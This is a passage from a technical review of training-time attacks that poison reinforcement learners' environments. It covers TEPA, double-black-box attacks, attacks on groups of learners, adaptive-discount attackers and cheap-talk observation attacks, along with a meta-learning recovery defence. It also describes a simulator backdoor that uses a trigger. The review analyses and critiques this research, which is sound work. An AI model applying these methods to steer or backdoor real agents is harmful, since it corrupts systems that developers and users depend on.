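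One proposal is for the attacker to choose the false dynamics at random. In an example, one side thinks there is a 50% chance that its opponent has an unlimited air defence, and sends out small drones to find out. The opponent tosses a coin once to decide whether to put up a defence throughout the tests, regardless of what it really has. The first side then learns nothing from the tests about the real defence, even if it knows about the coin toss.

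Lu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the damage when each possible set of dynamics has a different best policy. The learner's expected loss is at least the smallest loss a wrong policy can cause, multiplied by the probability that the learner's best guess about the true dynamics is wrong. In the drone example, the guess is wrong half the time, whatever defence the learner uses.

TEPA was designed to let an attacker choose which policy the learner adopts, and an attacker that relies on chance in this way can no longer do so. The proof also covers only what the learner can infer from its training. A learner that can try out the real environment before it starts work, as in the recovery experiments, gets new data that the attacker has not altered.

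## Attacking when both the learner and the environment are unknown

TEPA's attacker could infer the learner's policy from its behaviour, but still had to know how the environment worked. *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) removed that requirement with a double-black-box environment-poisoning attack (DBB-EPA), which does not use the learner's algorithm or policy, or the environment's transition probabilities or rewards. The attacker still works in rounds, changing environment settings such as the elevations of a grid or the strength of the wind. It needs a new attack cost because it can no longer calculate TEPA's.

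### Why the attacker cannot calculate the old cost

TEPA's cost is the divergence between two processes, each the product of transition probabilities T and a policy π. Calculating it takes three pieces of information:

- **The learner's policy π**, to measure how far it is from the target.
- **The dynamics T**, to measure the alteration and to work out how much time the learner spends in each state.
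- **The effect of each setting on T.** Even with a perfect model of the original environment, an attacker could not calculate what a stronger wind would do to it.

On a small grid, the attacker could estimate the missing probabilities by counting, because a 6×6 grid has only 144 combinations of cell and action and the learner tries many of them repeatedly. Counting does not work for a spacecraft whose state is its position, velocity and angle, because the spacecraft almost never returns to exactly the same state.

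The divergence also stops being useful when the current state and action fully determine the next state. Even a light breeze then moves the craft to a slightly different place, so the old and new distributions do not overlap and the divergence between them is infinite, just as it would be for a gale.

### Compressing what the attacker sees

The attacker can still watch the learner's trajectories, the sequences of states it visits and actions it takes. As in the black-box version of TEPA, an *encoder* turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers called a *latent representation*, z. That version's only decoder predicted the learner's actions. DBB-EPA adds a second decoder that predicts the next state, so z has to carry information about the environment as well as the policy.

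As before, the encoder reads one trajectory, τ₁, and the decoders use the result, z₁, to predict the moves in another from the same round, τ₂. The attacker adjusts all three networks to maximise

Σ over moves in τ₂ of [log f_π(a′ | s′, z₁) + log f_T(s′ | s, a, z₁)].

Here f_π is the probability the action decoder gave to the action the learner took, and f_T is the probability the dynamics decoder gave to the state that followed. The two terms correspond to π and T, so together the decoders are a learned model of the process that TEPA's cost requires.

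The attacker's state is now z and the current settings, e. The attacker knows e because it chose the settings, and it learns their effect from how z changes. After each round, the attacker uses the new recordings to improve the encoder and decoders before it calculates z and the attack cost. The rest of the round works as in TEPA.

The attacker's state omits some information that affects the learner's next update. A deep Q-network's replay buffer, for example, holds experience from earlier rounds with different settings, so two such learners can behave identically now but respond differently to the same change. The attacker's problem is therefore only approximately Markov.

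### A cost made of two distances

The attacker also runs the encoder on trajectories of the target policy in the unaltered environment, which gives it a target representation, z\*. The attack cost for a round is

c = (1 − ω) · [1 − cos(z, z\*)] + ω · ‖e − e₀‖ / ‖e_limit − e₀‖.

The function cos(z, z\*) is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The last fraction is the settings' distance from their original values, e₀, divided by the largest distance the attacker allows. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the alteration counts.

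The separate term for the alteration corrects a fault in TEPA's cost. In the robot example, making the slope steeper added almost nothing to that cost once the robot had stopped climbing. The representation z also misses such changes, because it comes from what the learner experienced. Xu and colleagues therefore measure changes to the settings directly. This is a rough measure of effort, since raising one cell by 6 units counts the same as raising all 36 cells by 1 unit each.

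The latent distance is harder to interpret than the divergence it replaces. The encoder is trained to make z useful for prediction, so the angle between two representations need not be proportional to the difference in behaviour. For example, the representations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but their policies would be opposites if the second number encoded whether the learner turns left or right. An attacker could in principle use the decoders to estimate the original divergence instead, at least where it is finite.

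The measure also shifts during training because the encoder keeps changing along with the strategy, so the same behaviour can have a different cost later. The attacker also learns from stored rounds, whose representations and costs come from older versions of the encoder.

### Smaller alterations take longer to learn

Xu and colleagues first tested the attack on TEPA's 3D grid world, where the attacker wanted the learner to reach the goal along the border. They used TEPA's measure of success, which does not depend on the encoder. Against a Q-learner, the attack did about as well as TEPA, which had full knowledge.

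An attack strategy trained on a Q-learner also worked on other learners. Q-learning and Sarsa learned the target policy within 500 episodes, while a Monte Carlo learner, which updates only at the end of each episode, had reached 80% by then. The Monte Carlo learner was also the slowest under TEPA.

To see what the weight ω does, the researchers trained strategies with six values of ω and measured the alteration when the attack had fully succeeded.

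| Weight on alteration (ω) | Distance from original terrain | Share of largest allowed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.55 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 17.88 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 17.61 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 16.49 | 41% |
| 0.4 | 16.43 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 16.11 | 40% |

(Xu and colleagues describe the last column as the percentage of settings altered. But it equals the distance divided by 40 in every row, so it appears to be the normalised distance from the cost formula.)

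Raising the weight ω from 0 to 0.5 reduced the alteration by a quarter, with about two thirds of that reduction coming between 0 and 0.1. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced it by only another 1.77, which is about as large as the reported variation within each setting. Training also took much longer, at about 800 episodes for ω = 0.5 compared with 300 for ω = 0.1. Each episode is a complete attack on a freshly reset learner.

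The cost formula may explain why a high weight makes training harder. At ω = 0.5, the alteration in the last row adds 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 to the cost of a round. An attacker that changed nothing would incur the same cost if the learner's representation already had a similarity of 0.6 to the target. At ω = 0.1, the corresponding figures are 0.045 for the alteration and 0.36 for doing nothing, so the attacker has a much clearer reason to act.

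Even the smallest of these alterations is large. Its distance of 16.11, if spread evenly over the 36 cells, would move each cell up or down by about 2.7 units. The paper compares the success rates of DBB-EPA and TEPA but not the size of their alterations, so it is unclear whether an attacker with less knowledge has to change the terrain more.

The attacker's lack of knowledge added little computing time. Learning the attack took 83,066 seconds (about 23 hours), compared with 69,537 seconds for TEPA. Using the finished strategy still took about 30 seconds.

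### Steering a simulated spacecraft with wind

The second test used LunarLander, a simulation in which the learner fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently between two flags. The attacker controlled the strength and direction of the wind. Its goal was to make the craft hover safely around the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 time steps and never land.

The learners were neural networks trained with DQN, PPO or plain policy gradient. The attacker changed the wind every 80 episodes. Xu and colleagues trained one attack strategy on a DQN proxy and another on a PPO proxy, then counted how many attack rounds each needed against each type of learner.

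| Strategy trained on | DQN learner | PPO learner | Plain policy-gradient learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| PPO | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The choice of proxy made no difference at this level of detail, but the learner's algorithm made a large difference. Xu and colleagues attribute the algorithm's effect to how often it updates the policy. DQN updates at every time step, whereas the plain policy-gradient learner updates once per episode, based on the return of the whole trajectory.

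The figure of ten rounds is less certain than the others. In Xu's thesis, the plot for the strategy trained on DQN shows only eight rounds. The plots for the plain policy-gradient learners run to at least 1,400 episodes, so their rounds were probably longer than 80 episodes.

### How to tell whether the spacecraft attack worked

In LunarLander, Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the cosine similarity between the learner's representation and the target's exceeded 90%. The attacker is trained to increase this same similarity, so if the encoder fails to distinguish hovering from some other behaviour, the attacker can induce that behaviour instead and still score highly.

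The decoders offer some protection, because their predictions would get worse if the encoder discarded important information about the policy. But good predictions on average do not guarantee that policies with 90% similarity behave in nearly the same way. Measuring how long each craft hovered, or how often it landed, would have been a more direct test. The paper reports neither, so the grid results are stronger evidence that the attack works.

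The representation also mixes the learner's policy with the wind. A strong upward wind makes descending difficult, so a craft may stay in the air because it cannot land rather than because it has learned to hover. Testing the learner in the original conditions would distinguish these explanations. Xu and colleagues say that the attacked DQN and PPO learners followed the target trajectories in the natural environment. Their evidence is a plot in which 500 trajectories from the attacked policy and 500 from the target policy form the same two clusters. However, this plot is also based on the encoder's representations.

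The DQN learner's similarity to the target fell towards the end of the first round and rose again after the attacker changed the wind. Xu's thesis presents this as a sign that the attack has to be sequential and adaptive. It does suggest that the first wind was not enough. But a fixed schedule of two winds, or the second wind from the start, might have worked equally well, and the experiments tested neither.

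### What the attacker still needs

Xu and colleagues say their attacker needs only the ability to alter the environment's settings, but in practice it must also see the learner's states and actions and have examples of the target behaviour in the original environment. For LunarLander, the researchers obtained these examples by training a separate agent with modified rewards.

The attacker also has to practise by running hundreds of complete attacks, each on a fresh learner, so it needs a copy of the environment that it can run, reset and adjust at will. It does not need to know the equations behind that copy. A copy is easy to get when the real learner also trains in a widely available simulator. If the learner is a robot on a real hillside, the attacker would have to build a simulator that matches the hillside closely enough for the strategy to transfer, and none of the experiments test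 such a transfer.

Li and colleagues also object that the 2022 attack lacks a workable scheme for changing the settings that determine the dynamics, and the 2022 paper does take this ability for granted. Their own attacker avoids the problem by falsifying the learner's records of what happened, but that requires access to the learner's data, which DBB-EPA was designed not to need.

A supplier of simulators would have the necessary access. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes an attack called Daze, which trains the learner to take a target action whenever a particular trigger appears in its input. If the learner takes any other action when the trigger appears, the simulator ignores its choices for a while and carries out random actions instead. The learner finds that it keeps control by taking the target action, and the attacker does not have to falsify rewards or change the underlying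 dynamics.

Like TEPA, DBB-EPA assumes that the learner does not notice the attack, which is a strong assumption when the wind changes abruptly every 80 episodes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some learners can detect and adapt to changes in an environment's settings, though most do not account for an opponent choosing those changes. They suggest using such learners as proxies in future work.

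A learner that detected a change in its environment would still need to determine how to respond. Developers often vary the training environment on purpose, because this makes policies more general. Xu's thesis therefore argues that a learner should not resist every change, and that a good defence would distinguish malicious changes from natural ones, a problem it leaves for future work.

### Recovering without detecting the attack

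The server-based defence from the previous section, which Xu and colleagues presented at a 2022 workshop as a *policy-resilience mechanism*, repairs the policy after training, so it does not need to detect anything. The repair has three stages and relies on the fact that the attacker changes the environment's settings but not its basic structure.

**Preparation** takes place during training, while the server builds the shared model of the environment. Ordinary averaging would look for one model that fits all the environments reasonably well. The server instead uses *meta-learning*, which looks for a model that is easy to adapt. It splits each learner's data into two sets, A and B, and chooses the model's parameters θ to solve

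min over θ of the average over learners of L(B; θ′), where θ′ = θ − α ∇L(A; θ).

Here L is the prediction error and α is the learning rate. Each learner adjusts the shared model to its own environment using set A, and the server evaluates θ by how well the adjusted model predicts set B. The raw data stay with the learner, which sends only the resulting errors or gradients.

**Diagnosis** comes after training, when the learner makes the same kind of adjustment using a few episodes from the real environment.

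**Recovery** uses the adjusted model to improve the policy. A learner that plans ahead can simply plan with the new model. A learner that relies on value estimates uses the model to imagine h further steps, and moves its estimates towards

r + γr₁ + … + γʰrₕ + γʰ⁺¹Q.

The rewards r₁ to rₕ come from the imagined steps, and Q is the learner's existing estimate of what follows. Keeping h small prevents errors in the model from building up, but it leaves an estimate from the altered environment in the target. Xu and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function and when an episode ends, though they note that it could learn both.

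### How well recovery works

In the grid-world tests described earlier, the advantage of meta-learning grew as the attacker altered more terrains. A shared model built by averaging worked as well as the meta-learned model when the attacker had altered one learner's terrain, and somewhat worse when half of the terrains were altered. When all ten were altered, the averaged model failed completely, while the meta-learned model still worked.

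The results with fewer altered terrains were easier to achieve because all ten learners started with the same natural terrain. Any learner whose terrain the attacker left unaltered trained on the terrain where the others would later work, so the shared model could learn that terrain directly. Only the test with all ten terrains altered shows that the mechanism can adapt to a terrain missing from its training data.

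A second set of tests used CartPole. The learner trained with a pole of length 0.5 and then balanced poles with lengths between 0.1 and 0.9. With the shared model, a learner based on value estimates nearly reached the maximum score of 500 within ten episodes. When it tried to build its own model without the server, it did worse than if it had kept its old policy. A learner that planned ahead did better with its own model than with none, but worse than with the shared one.

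These tests were meant to represent DBB-EPA, but the attacker changed the pole only once, at the start of training. They show that the mechanism can cope with a different pole, but they don't show that it can undo a sequence of changes designed to teach a target policy. Xu and colleagues also don't give the pole lengths for the other nine learners. Those lengths matter because, according to Xu's thesis, a model trained in only one altered environment does not learn to adapt.

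### What the defence needs from other learners

To use the mechanism, a learner needs a server with data from other learners whose environments share the same structure, though the learner need not have contributed data itself. Xu and colleagues give the example of a transport agency that collects road conditions from many self-driving vehicles. The learner also needs a few episodes in the real environment before it starts work, which could be risky for a vehicle with a corrupted driving policy.

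The other learners and the server must also be trustworthy. The mechanism tolerates a learner whose terrain the attacker has altered, because that learner still sends accurate information about it. A learner under the attacker's control could send false information, but Xu and colleagues assume this does not happen.

*Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) shows the danger of attacks in a related setting, federated reinforcement learning. The learners train separately on the same task and send their policies to a server, which combines them and sends the result back. The attacker does not know the environment's dynamics, but it controls a few of the learners and falsifies what they observe, such as their rewards, within a fixed limit.

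Ma and colleagues tested the attack on six simulated tasks, including CartPole and LunarLander, and found that a few malicious learners could make the shared policy worse for every learner. This result does not apply directly to the policy-resilience mechanism, because that mechanism shares a model of the environment rather than a policy. But every learner that recovers starts from the shared model, so an attacker who corrupted it could interfere with all of their recoveries.

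## Attacking a group, and forcing a longer route

TEPA and DBB-EPA each attack a single learner, and in the grid world the route they teach is no longer than the one the learner would have chosen without the attack. Two later studies drop these simplifications. *Poisoning the Well* (Bector, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses one sequence of terrain changes to steer a group of learners. *Adaptive Discounting of Training Time Attacks* (Bector, Aradhya and colleagues, 2024) tries to teach a single learner a route three times as long as the shortest one.

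Both attacks take place in the 3D grid world and are black-box with respect to the learners. They are white-box with respect to the environment, because the attacker knows the transition probabilities and includes them in its state.

### One terrain for many learners

An attacker facing a group of learners makes one change per round, which applies to all of them. A change that moves one learner towards the target may set another back. The learners also affect each other indirectly, because one learner's failure to respond influences the attacker's next change to everyone's terrain. A workshop version of *Poisoning the Well* compares this to a computer game whose developer wants all players to play a certain way but can release only one new version at a time.

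The experiments cover three kinds of group:

- **Implicit collective.** Each learner trains in its own copy of the terrain, using Q-learning, and cannot perceive the others.
- **Swarm collective.** The learners share one terrain and see each other's positions. A single deep Q-network controls all of them and learns from all their experience.
- **True collective.** The learners again share a terrain and a network, but the network also receives a label for the learner it is controlling, and each learner explores with its own random seed. Their behaviour can therefore differ.

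In the shared terrains, an episode ends as soon as one learner reaches the goal, which adds some competition.

Group size means different things for a swarm and an implicit collective. A swarm of five is close to a single learner gathering experience in five places at once, because one network without labels controls all its members. By contrast, an implicit collective of five contains five separate Q-tables.

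### Describing a group of any size

The attacker's strategy is a neural network with a fixed number of inputs, so it needs a description of the group that has the same length for 3 learners as for 20. The attacker builds this description in three steps:

1. For each learner, it records the last action the learner took in every cell, or "no action" if the learner never visited the cell.
2. An encoder compresses each record into a normal distribution over a short list of numbers. The spread of the distribution expresses how unsure the attacker is about that learner's policy.
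3. The attacker averages these distributions into one.

TEPA's black-box version and DBB-EPA encode recent trajectories instead, which contain no information about cells the learner has not visited recently. Longer recordings would cover more cells but also include more outdated behaviour. The learners in this study update after every move, so an attacker cannot tell from an old action whether the learner might still take it.

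The encoder is part of a variational autoencoder. If φ_k is the distribution for learner k, the attacker trains the encoder and a decoder q to maximise

E over z drawn from φ_k of [log q(a | z, s)] − D(φ_k ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term measures how well the decoder predicts the learner's recorded actions a in states s from the compressed description z. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a standard normal distribution. It keeps all learners' descriptions in the same region, so an average of several descriptions is more likely to be meaningful.

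To average the distributions, the attacker uses the *Wasserstein distance*, W. If two distributions are piles of sand, this distance measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, counting both how much sand has to move and how far. The group's description is the *barycentre*, the distribution φ that minimises

(1/K) Σ over k of W²(φ_k, φ),

where K is the number of learners.

For normal distributions in one dimension, the barycentre's mean is the average of the learners' means, and its standard deviation is the average of their standard deviations. If two learners have means of −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, their barycentre has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which describes a behaviour that neither learner has. Two learners that both had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 would have the same barycentre, so an attacker that sees only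 the barycentre cannot distinguish a divided group from a united one. Bector and colleagues acknowledge that a single barycentre ignores subgroups, and they rely on the attack to bring the learners together.

The description also leaves out the exact policies, so the attacker's decision process is only partly observable. The workshop version treats the description as if it were the full state and treats whatever the description omits as randomness in the transition function. It takes this idea from belief MDPs, a standard way to plan with hidden information. But a record of last actions, unlike a belief state, does not contain everything that past observations reveal about the hidden part.

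### How the group attack scores success

The attacker trains its strategy to minimise TEPA's divergence-rate cost. For implicit collectives, the researchers calculated this cost from the proxy learners' actual policies. For the shared terrains, they calculated it only from observed behaviour, a setting they call *ultra-black-box*.

They evaluated the finished attacks with three other measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of target cells in which the target action is the learner's most likely choice.
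- **Softmax accuracy** is the average probability that the learner takes the target action in those cells.
- **Effort** is the average change in elevation per cell in the latest round. It can be at most 1, because the attacker can move each cell up or down by at most one unit per round.

Effort defined in this way is a poor measure of the total alteration. An attacker that raised a cell by one unit in each of five rounds and then stopped would have an effort of zero, although the cell would still be five units too high. A low effort at the end of an attack means that the terrain has stopped changing, but it may still be far from its original shape.

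### Results by group size

Bector and colleagues compared the barycentre with an extended version of TEPA that joins the learners' descriptions end to end. This keeps more information, but the resulting strategy only works for groups of the size it was trained on. Each attack lasted up to 15 rounds. The researchers tested every strategy on 20 groups, half initialised in the same way as the training groups and half differently.

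| Group | Sizes | Accuracy with barycentre | Accuracy with joined descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit collective | 1 to 3 | reaches 100%, most slowly for one learner | 100% within three rounds for one learner, lower for larger groups |
| Swarm collective | up to 5 | above 90% | about 90% for three learners, 60–80% for other sizes |
| True collective | up to 20 | roughly 80% or more | about 90% for three learners, 40–60% for larger groups |

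(The percentages for joined descriptions come from the workshop version.)

The extended TEPA also records and encodes behaviour as trajectories, while the barycentre method uses last actions. With one learner there is nothing to average or join, so any difference in results must come from this choice. TEPA did better in that case, so the barycentre method's lead in larger groups probably comes from averaging.

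Bector and colleagues suggest that joined descriptions overload the attacker with information. Another possible reason is that averaging cancels out some of the random differences between learners. This would also explain why the barycentre worked better for two or three learners than for one.

In implicit collectives, the attacker using joined descriptions began by changing nearly every cell by close to the maximum, an effort of 0.8 to 1.0, while the attacker using the barycentre began at 0.4 to 0.6. Both ended below 0.2. In large true collectives, the barycentre attacker was still changing the environment by 0.3 to 0.4 per cell at the end of the 15 rounds, so those attacks had not settled.

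In the shared terrains, accuracy dropped after each tweak and then climbed to a new high before the next one. According to the workshop version, this suggests that the attacker accepts short-term losses for long-term gains. But each drop and recovery happens within one round, so an attacker that cared only about accuracy at the end of the current round would produce the same pattern. A round that ended with lower accuracy than the one before but made a later round more successful would be evidence of planning across rounds.

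The researchers also trained attack strategies on groups of one size and used them on groups of other sizes. In implicit collectives, a strategy trained on three learners worked equally well on 10 or 20, reaching 100% accuracy. The strategy transfers because the learners use the same algorithm, have the same goal and do not interact, so a terrain that makes the target route best for one makes it best for all. Wu and colleagues describe the method as designed for multi-agent systems, but it transfers best between groups of such independent learners.

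In the shared terrains, accuracy fell as the test group grew, though it fell less when the training group was also large. It fell more for true collectives than for swarms, probably because members of a true collective can behave differently from each other. None of the experiments mixed learners with different algorithms or goals, or let learners join or leave during an attack.

### A route three times as long

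When the target route is as long as the best one, the attacker only has to remove whatever made the learner prefer the other route, but it has to do far more when the target route is much longer.

Suppose the shortest route takes 4 moves, the target route takes 12, and each move gives the learner a reward of −1. If a failed move leaves the learner where it was, and moves on the short route succeed with probability p, the short route takes 4/p moves on average. Without discounting, the target route has the higher expected total reward only if p is below 1/3, even when every move on it succeeds. The attacker also has to block every shortcut from the target route back to a shorter one.

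As with the robot on the slope, the attacker has to keep the terrain altered for as long as the learner keeps exploring. Accuracy and effort conflict for as long as the attack lasts, so how the attacker weighs them matters much more than it would with an easier target, where the attacker might hope to get perfect accuracy while leaving the terrain almost unaltered.

### The objection to a single combined cost

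TEPA's cost fixes the balance between the learner's behaviour and the alteration to the terrain. Bector and colleagues object that such a cost cannot properly distinguish an accurate attack that alters the terrain moderately from a less accurate one that alters it slightly.

For example, suppose that one attack leaves a policy distance of 0.1 and a terrain alteration of 0.4, and another leaves a policy distance of 0.4 and an alteration of 0.1. Both have a cost of 0.5. An attacker who cares mainly about the learner's behaviour would want the first result, but the cost does not favour it over the second.

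A weighted sum, like the one in DBB-EPA, would break this tie. Bector and colleagues reject weighted sums because some differences in behaviour and terrain cancel out. For example, a learner may try to move left while an altered slope carries it right, where the target policy would have taken it. A weighted sum would count both the wrong action and the altered slope, even though the learner ends up in the intended place.

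This argument also applies to TEPA's cost. Its terrain and policy terms cannot be negative, so one can never offset the other. The objection about the fixed balance is the stronger of the two. A weighted sum, which the 2024 study did not test, would resolve it.

### A discount factor that changes during the attack

Bector and colleagues instead make the attacker's reward depend only on how close the learner is to the target behaviour, and have effort affect the attacker's discount factor. They call the resulting algorithm γDDPG.

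It is based on DDPG, the algorithm from which TD3 was developed. DDPG trains two networks. The actor, σ, picks a tweak for each attacker state x, and the critic, Q, estimates the total future reward that follows. After each round, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate towards a target value:

y = r + γ Q′(x′, σ′(x′)),

where r is the reward, x′ is the new state, and Q′ and σ′ are copies of the two networks that change more slowly. This is the same kind of target, known as a Bellman target, that the learner uses in Q-learning. γDDPG replaces the constant γ with a value calculated for each round i:

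yᵢ = rᵢ + γᵢ Q′(xᵢ, σ′(xᵢ)).

Here xᵢ is the state at the end of the round. The discount γᵢ rises with the distance between the current situation and the attacker's ideal, in which the learner follows the target policy on the original terrain. The algorithm scales this distance to a fixed range, such as 0.80 to 0.99, and stores γᵢ with the rest of the round's record. The attacker's total reward becomes

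r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + …

Bector and colleagues think of the discount as a search radius. When the learner is behaving well on nearly unaltered terrain, γᵢ is low and the attacker looks for improvements only a few changes away. When accuracy is poor or the alteration is large, γᵢ rises and the attacker considers more distant states, including ones with less alteration. They also expect a shorter horizon to help because the attacker's view of the learner is incomplete, which makes distant rewards hard to predict.

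A variable discount limits the search, but it also changes which attacks have the highest total reward. If the reward is the accuracy itself, an attack that holds the learner at 90% accuracy for 15 rounds, with so little alteration that γᵢ is 0.80 throughout, has a discounted total of about 4.3. An attack that holds the learner at 50% accuracy for 15 rounds, with an alteration large enough that γᵢ is 0.99, has a total of about 7.0. The attacker would prefer the second attack, although it achieves lower accuracy with a larger alteration.

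The preference reverses if the reward is a penalty for the share of cells the learner gets wrong. The accurate attack then totals about −0.5 and the other −7.0. The method can therefore favour accurate, low-effort attacks only if the rewards are zero or negative. Bector and colleagues describe the reward in words as closeness to the target behaviour, which fits either version.

The paper's tests with constant discounts also raise doubts about the search-radius explanation. Strategies trained with lower discounts used more effort, both during training and in later tests, but they should have used less if a low discount kept the attacker close to the original terrain.

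### Divergence rate or Wasserstein distance

The study compares four ways to calculate the distance that sets the discount. They differ in the measure they use and in whose policy they combine with the altered terrain.

| Signal | Policy on the altered terrain | Measure | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLR | the learner's | divergence rate | accuracy and effort |
| WD | the learner's | Wasserstein distance | accuracy and effort |
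| TargetKLR | the target policy | divergence rate | effort only |
| TargetWD | the target policy | Wasserstein distance | effort only |

All four compare the result with the target policy on the original terrain. In the two target versions, both sides use the same policy, so any difference comes from the terrain.

The divergence rate ignores how far apart the outcomes are. The Wasserstein distance used here compares where the two processes are likely to be after k steps:

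W₁(p, q) = min over β of E over (x, y) drawn from β of d(x, y).

A transport plan β matches the probability in p with the probability in q, and d is the distance between two outcomes. Suppose the target policy always takes the learner to a certain cell within k steps. The Wasserstein distance is small if the learner ends up in a neighbouring cell instead, and large if it ends up in the opposite corner. The divergence is infinite in both cases, because the target policy never leads to either cell.

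The Wasserstein distance is also less sensitive to occasional stray actions. The attacker estimates the learner's policy from the learner's last few actions in each cell, so the estimate is noisy. Because the target policy in this study always takes the target action, a single stray action makes the exact KLR infinite, and a program has to substitute a finite number. The same action changes the Wasserstein distance only in proportion to how often it occurs and how far it takes the learner.

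The experiments do not isolate this difference, because the researchers also gave each measure its own range of discounts. After a short trial with one random seed, they chose 0.90 to 0.99 for the divergence rate and 0.80 to 0.99 for the Wasserstein distance. They gave the measures different ranges to give the divergence rate a better chance, and report that the Wasserstein distance was more accurate in every range they tried. One advantage they see in an adaptive discount is that the attacker does not have to search for the best constant value, but here the attacker has to choose the two ends of a range instead.

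### Results during training and in later tests

The learner used Q-learning on a 4×4 grid and trained for 80 episodes in each round. It chose actions by a softmax rule, which favours actions with higher estimates but explores a lot early on. An attack lasted up to 15 rounds and ended early if accuracy reached 100%. The researchers trained each version of γDDPG with four random seeds.

They first tried constant discounts of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and found the best balance at 0.90. At that value, accuracy in the last of 15 rounds counts about 23% as much as accuracy in the first, compared with 4% at 0.80 and 87% at 0.99.

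During training, the constant discount of 0.90 produced more accurate attacks than any of the four adaptive discounts. The ranking changed when the researchers took the best strategy from each method and used it in 20 new attacks, half on learners initialised with the same random seed as in training and half on learners with other seeds. WD then had the highest accuracy and the lowest average effort. TargetKLR and the constant discount both ended at about 65% accuracy, and TargetWD at about 50%.

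An accuracy of 65% is far too low for the attack to work. On a target route with 12 decisions, the learner would prefer the right action in only about eight.

WD beat every other method on both accuracy and effort in all 20 attacks. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired results differ consistently, gave a p-value of about one in a million for each comparison, the lowest possible with 20 pairs. But the test compares only one selected strategy per method, so it provides strong evidence that the chosen WD strategy was better than the other chosen strategies, but little evidence about whether training with WD would usually produce a better strategy. The training results, which cover all four seeds, favour the constant discount.

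The ranking of the methods depends heavily on the criterion. In an earlier version of the study, *Should Importance of an Attack’s Future be Determined by its Current Success?*, Bector, Xu and colleagues (2023) judged the methods by their results during training and chose TargetWD because it used less effort. In the later tests, TargetWD was the less accurate of the two effort-only signals.

### Why TEPA stalled

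The researchers also trained TEPA to teach the longer route. TEPA's accuracy stopped improving after about 11,000 of some 20,000 training episodes, then fluctuated within a narrow range. In the later tests, its best strategy was less accurate than those from WD and TargetKLR. Bector and colleagues conclude that TEPA was stuck in a local optimum, a strategy that no small change would improve.

The combined cost could well cause this. As with the steepened slope, each tweak adds to the cost before the learner changes its behaviour, and a much longer route takes many tweaks. An attacker may then settle for a partly successful attack that alters the terrain less.

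However, the evidence comes from a single training run with one seed, because TEPA was so slow. The 2023 version reports that TEPA's attacks took 180 times as long as γDDPG's. Another seed might have got past the point where this run stalled. TEPA also had fewer chances to produce a good strategy, since the researchers could pick the best of four runs for each of the other methods.

The two methods also differ in that TEPA trained its encoder alongside the strategy and used a constant discount of 0.95, while γDDPG started with a trained encoder. To test the objection to the combined cost directly, the researchers would have had to use that cost as the reward in their own program and change nothing else.

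The constant discount of 0.90 comes closest to such a test. It ran in the same program as the adaptive versions and used the reward based on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was about the same as TargetKLR's, which was higher than TEPA's. Much of the improvement over TEPA may therefore have come from removing effort from the reward or from other design differences, rather than from the adaptive discount.

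### Beyond small grids

Both the group attack and γDDPG need an environment with a limited number of discrete states. The attacker has to record an action for every state, and the divergence rate and the adaptive discounts are also formulated for discrete states and actions. Neither method would work unchanged on the spacecraft from DBB-EPA's tests.

The doctoral thesis *Manipulating adaptive processes by constructive training-time attacks* (Bector, 2024) extends both attacks by training a model that maps a large or continuous environment onto a small set of discrete states. It also introduces *macro actions* to give the attacker fewer tweaks to choose from. In large discrete environments, these changes made the attacker more efficient without making its attacks less successful.

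## Training the attacker over whole learning runs

TEPA and the methods that grew out of it score the attacker after every round of the learner's training. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) instead waits until the learner has finished training, then improves the attacker's strategy using a single score for the whole run. The attacker can only add numbers to what the learner observes, and cannot change the rewards or the terrain.

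### Extra inputs with no information about the task

In CartPole, the learner normally sees four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation speed. In this attack, the attacker adds a message after those four numbers.

The message is m = f(s), where s is the true state and f is a function that the attacker fixes before training starts. The learner therefore observes (s, f(s)) instead of s. The paper calls this setting a *cheap talk MDP*, after the economists' term for messages that don't directly affect payoffs. The attacker cannot hide any part of s or change the rewards or the dynamics. Because f is deterministic and fixed, the messages cannot make the environment look noisy or unstable. The attacker also never sees the learner's actions or parameters, so the learner is a black box during the attack.

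The message contains no information about the task, since f(s) depends only on s, which the learner already has. Changing f does not change the return of any behaviour, so a learner that reached the optimal policy π\*(u) would behave the same way whatever the attacker sent. Under the one-shot formula, the attack should therefore be impossible. It can only work on learners that fall short of π\*(u) or take a long time to reach it.

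### Why a neural network is vulnerable and a table is not

A tabular Q-learner would need a row for every combination of state and message. But each state always comes with the same message, so the learner uses only one row per state. The messages in effect rename the rows, and the learner updates them exactly as it would without the messages. Lu, Willi and colleagues prove that the attacker cannot influence any tabular learner, or any learner that is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy. For the second group, the guarantee covers only the policy the learner reaches given enough data, so the messages might still slow its learning.

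A neural network uses the same weights for every state instead of separate rows, so an update in one state changes its estimates in others. The message can alter how much those estimates change.

For example, suppose there are two states, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the learner is a very small network that estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of its inputs. When an estimate is too low by e, the learner raises each weight by 0.1 × e × the corresponding input. Without a message, a visit to the first state corrects a tenth of the error there and does not change the second state's estimate.

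Now the attacker appends the message 3 in both states. A visit to the first state raises the weight on its own input by 0.1e and the weight on the message by 0.3e. The first state's estimate rises by 0.1e + 3 × 0.3e = e, and the second state's estimate rises by 0.9e without a visit. If the two states have different values, each visit to one undoes most of what the learner had learned about the other. With a message of 5, the first state's estimate rises by 2.6e, which overshoots so far that the error grows by 60% on every visit and learning breaks down.

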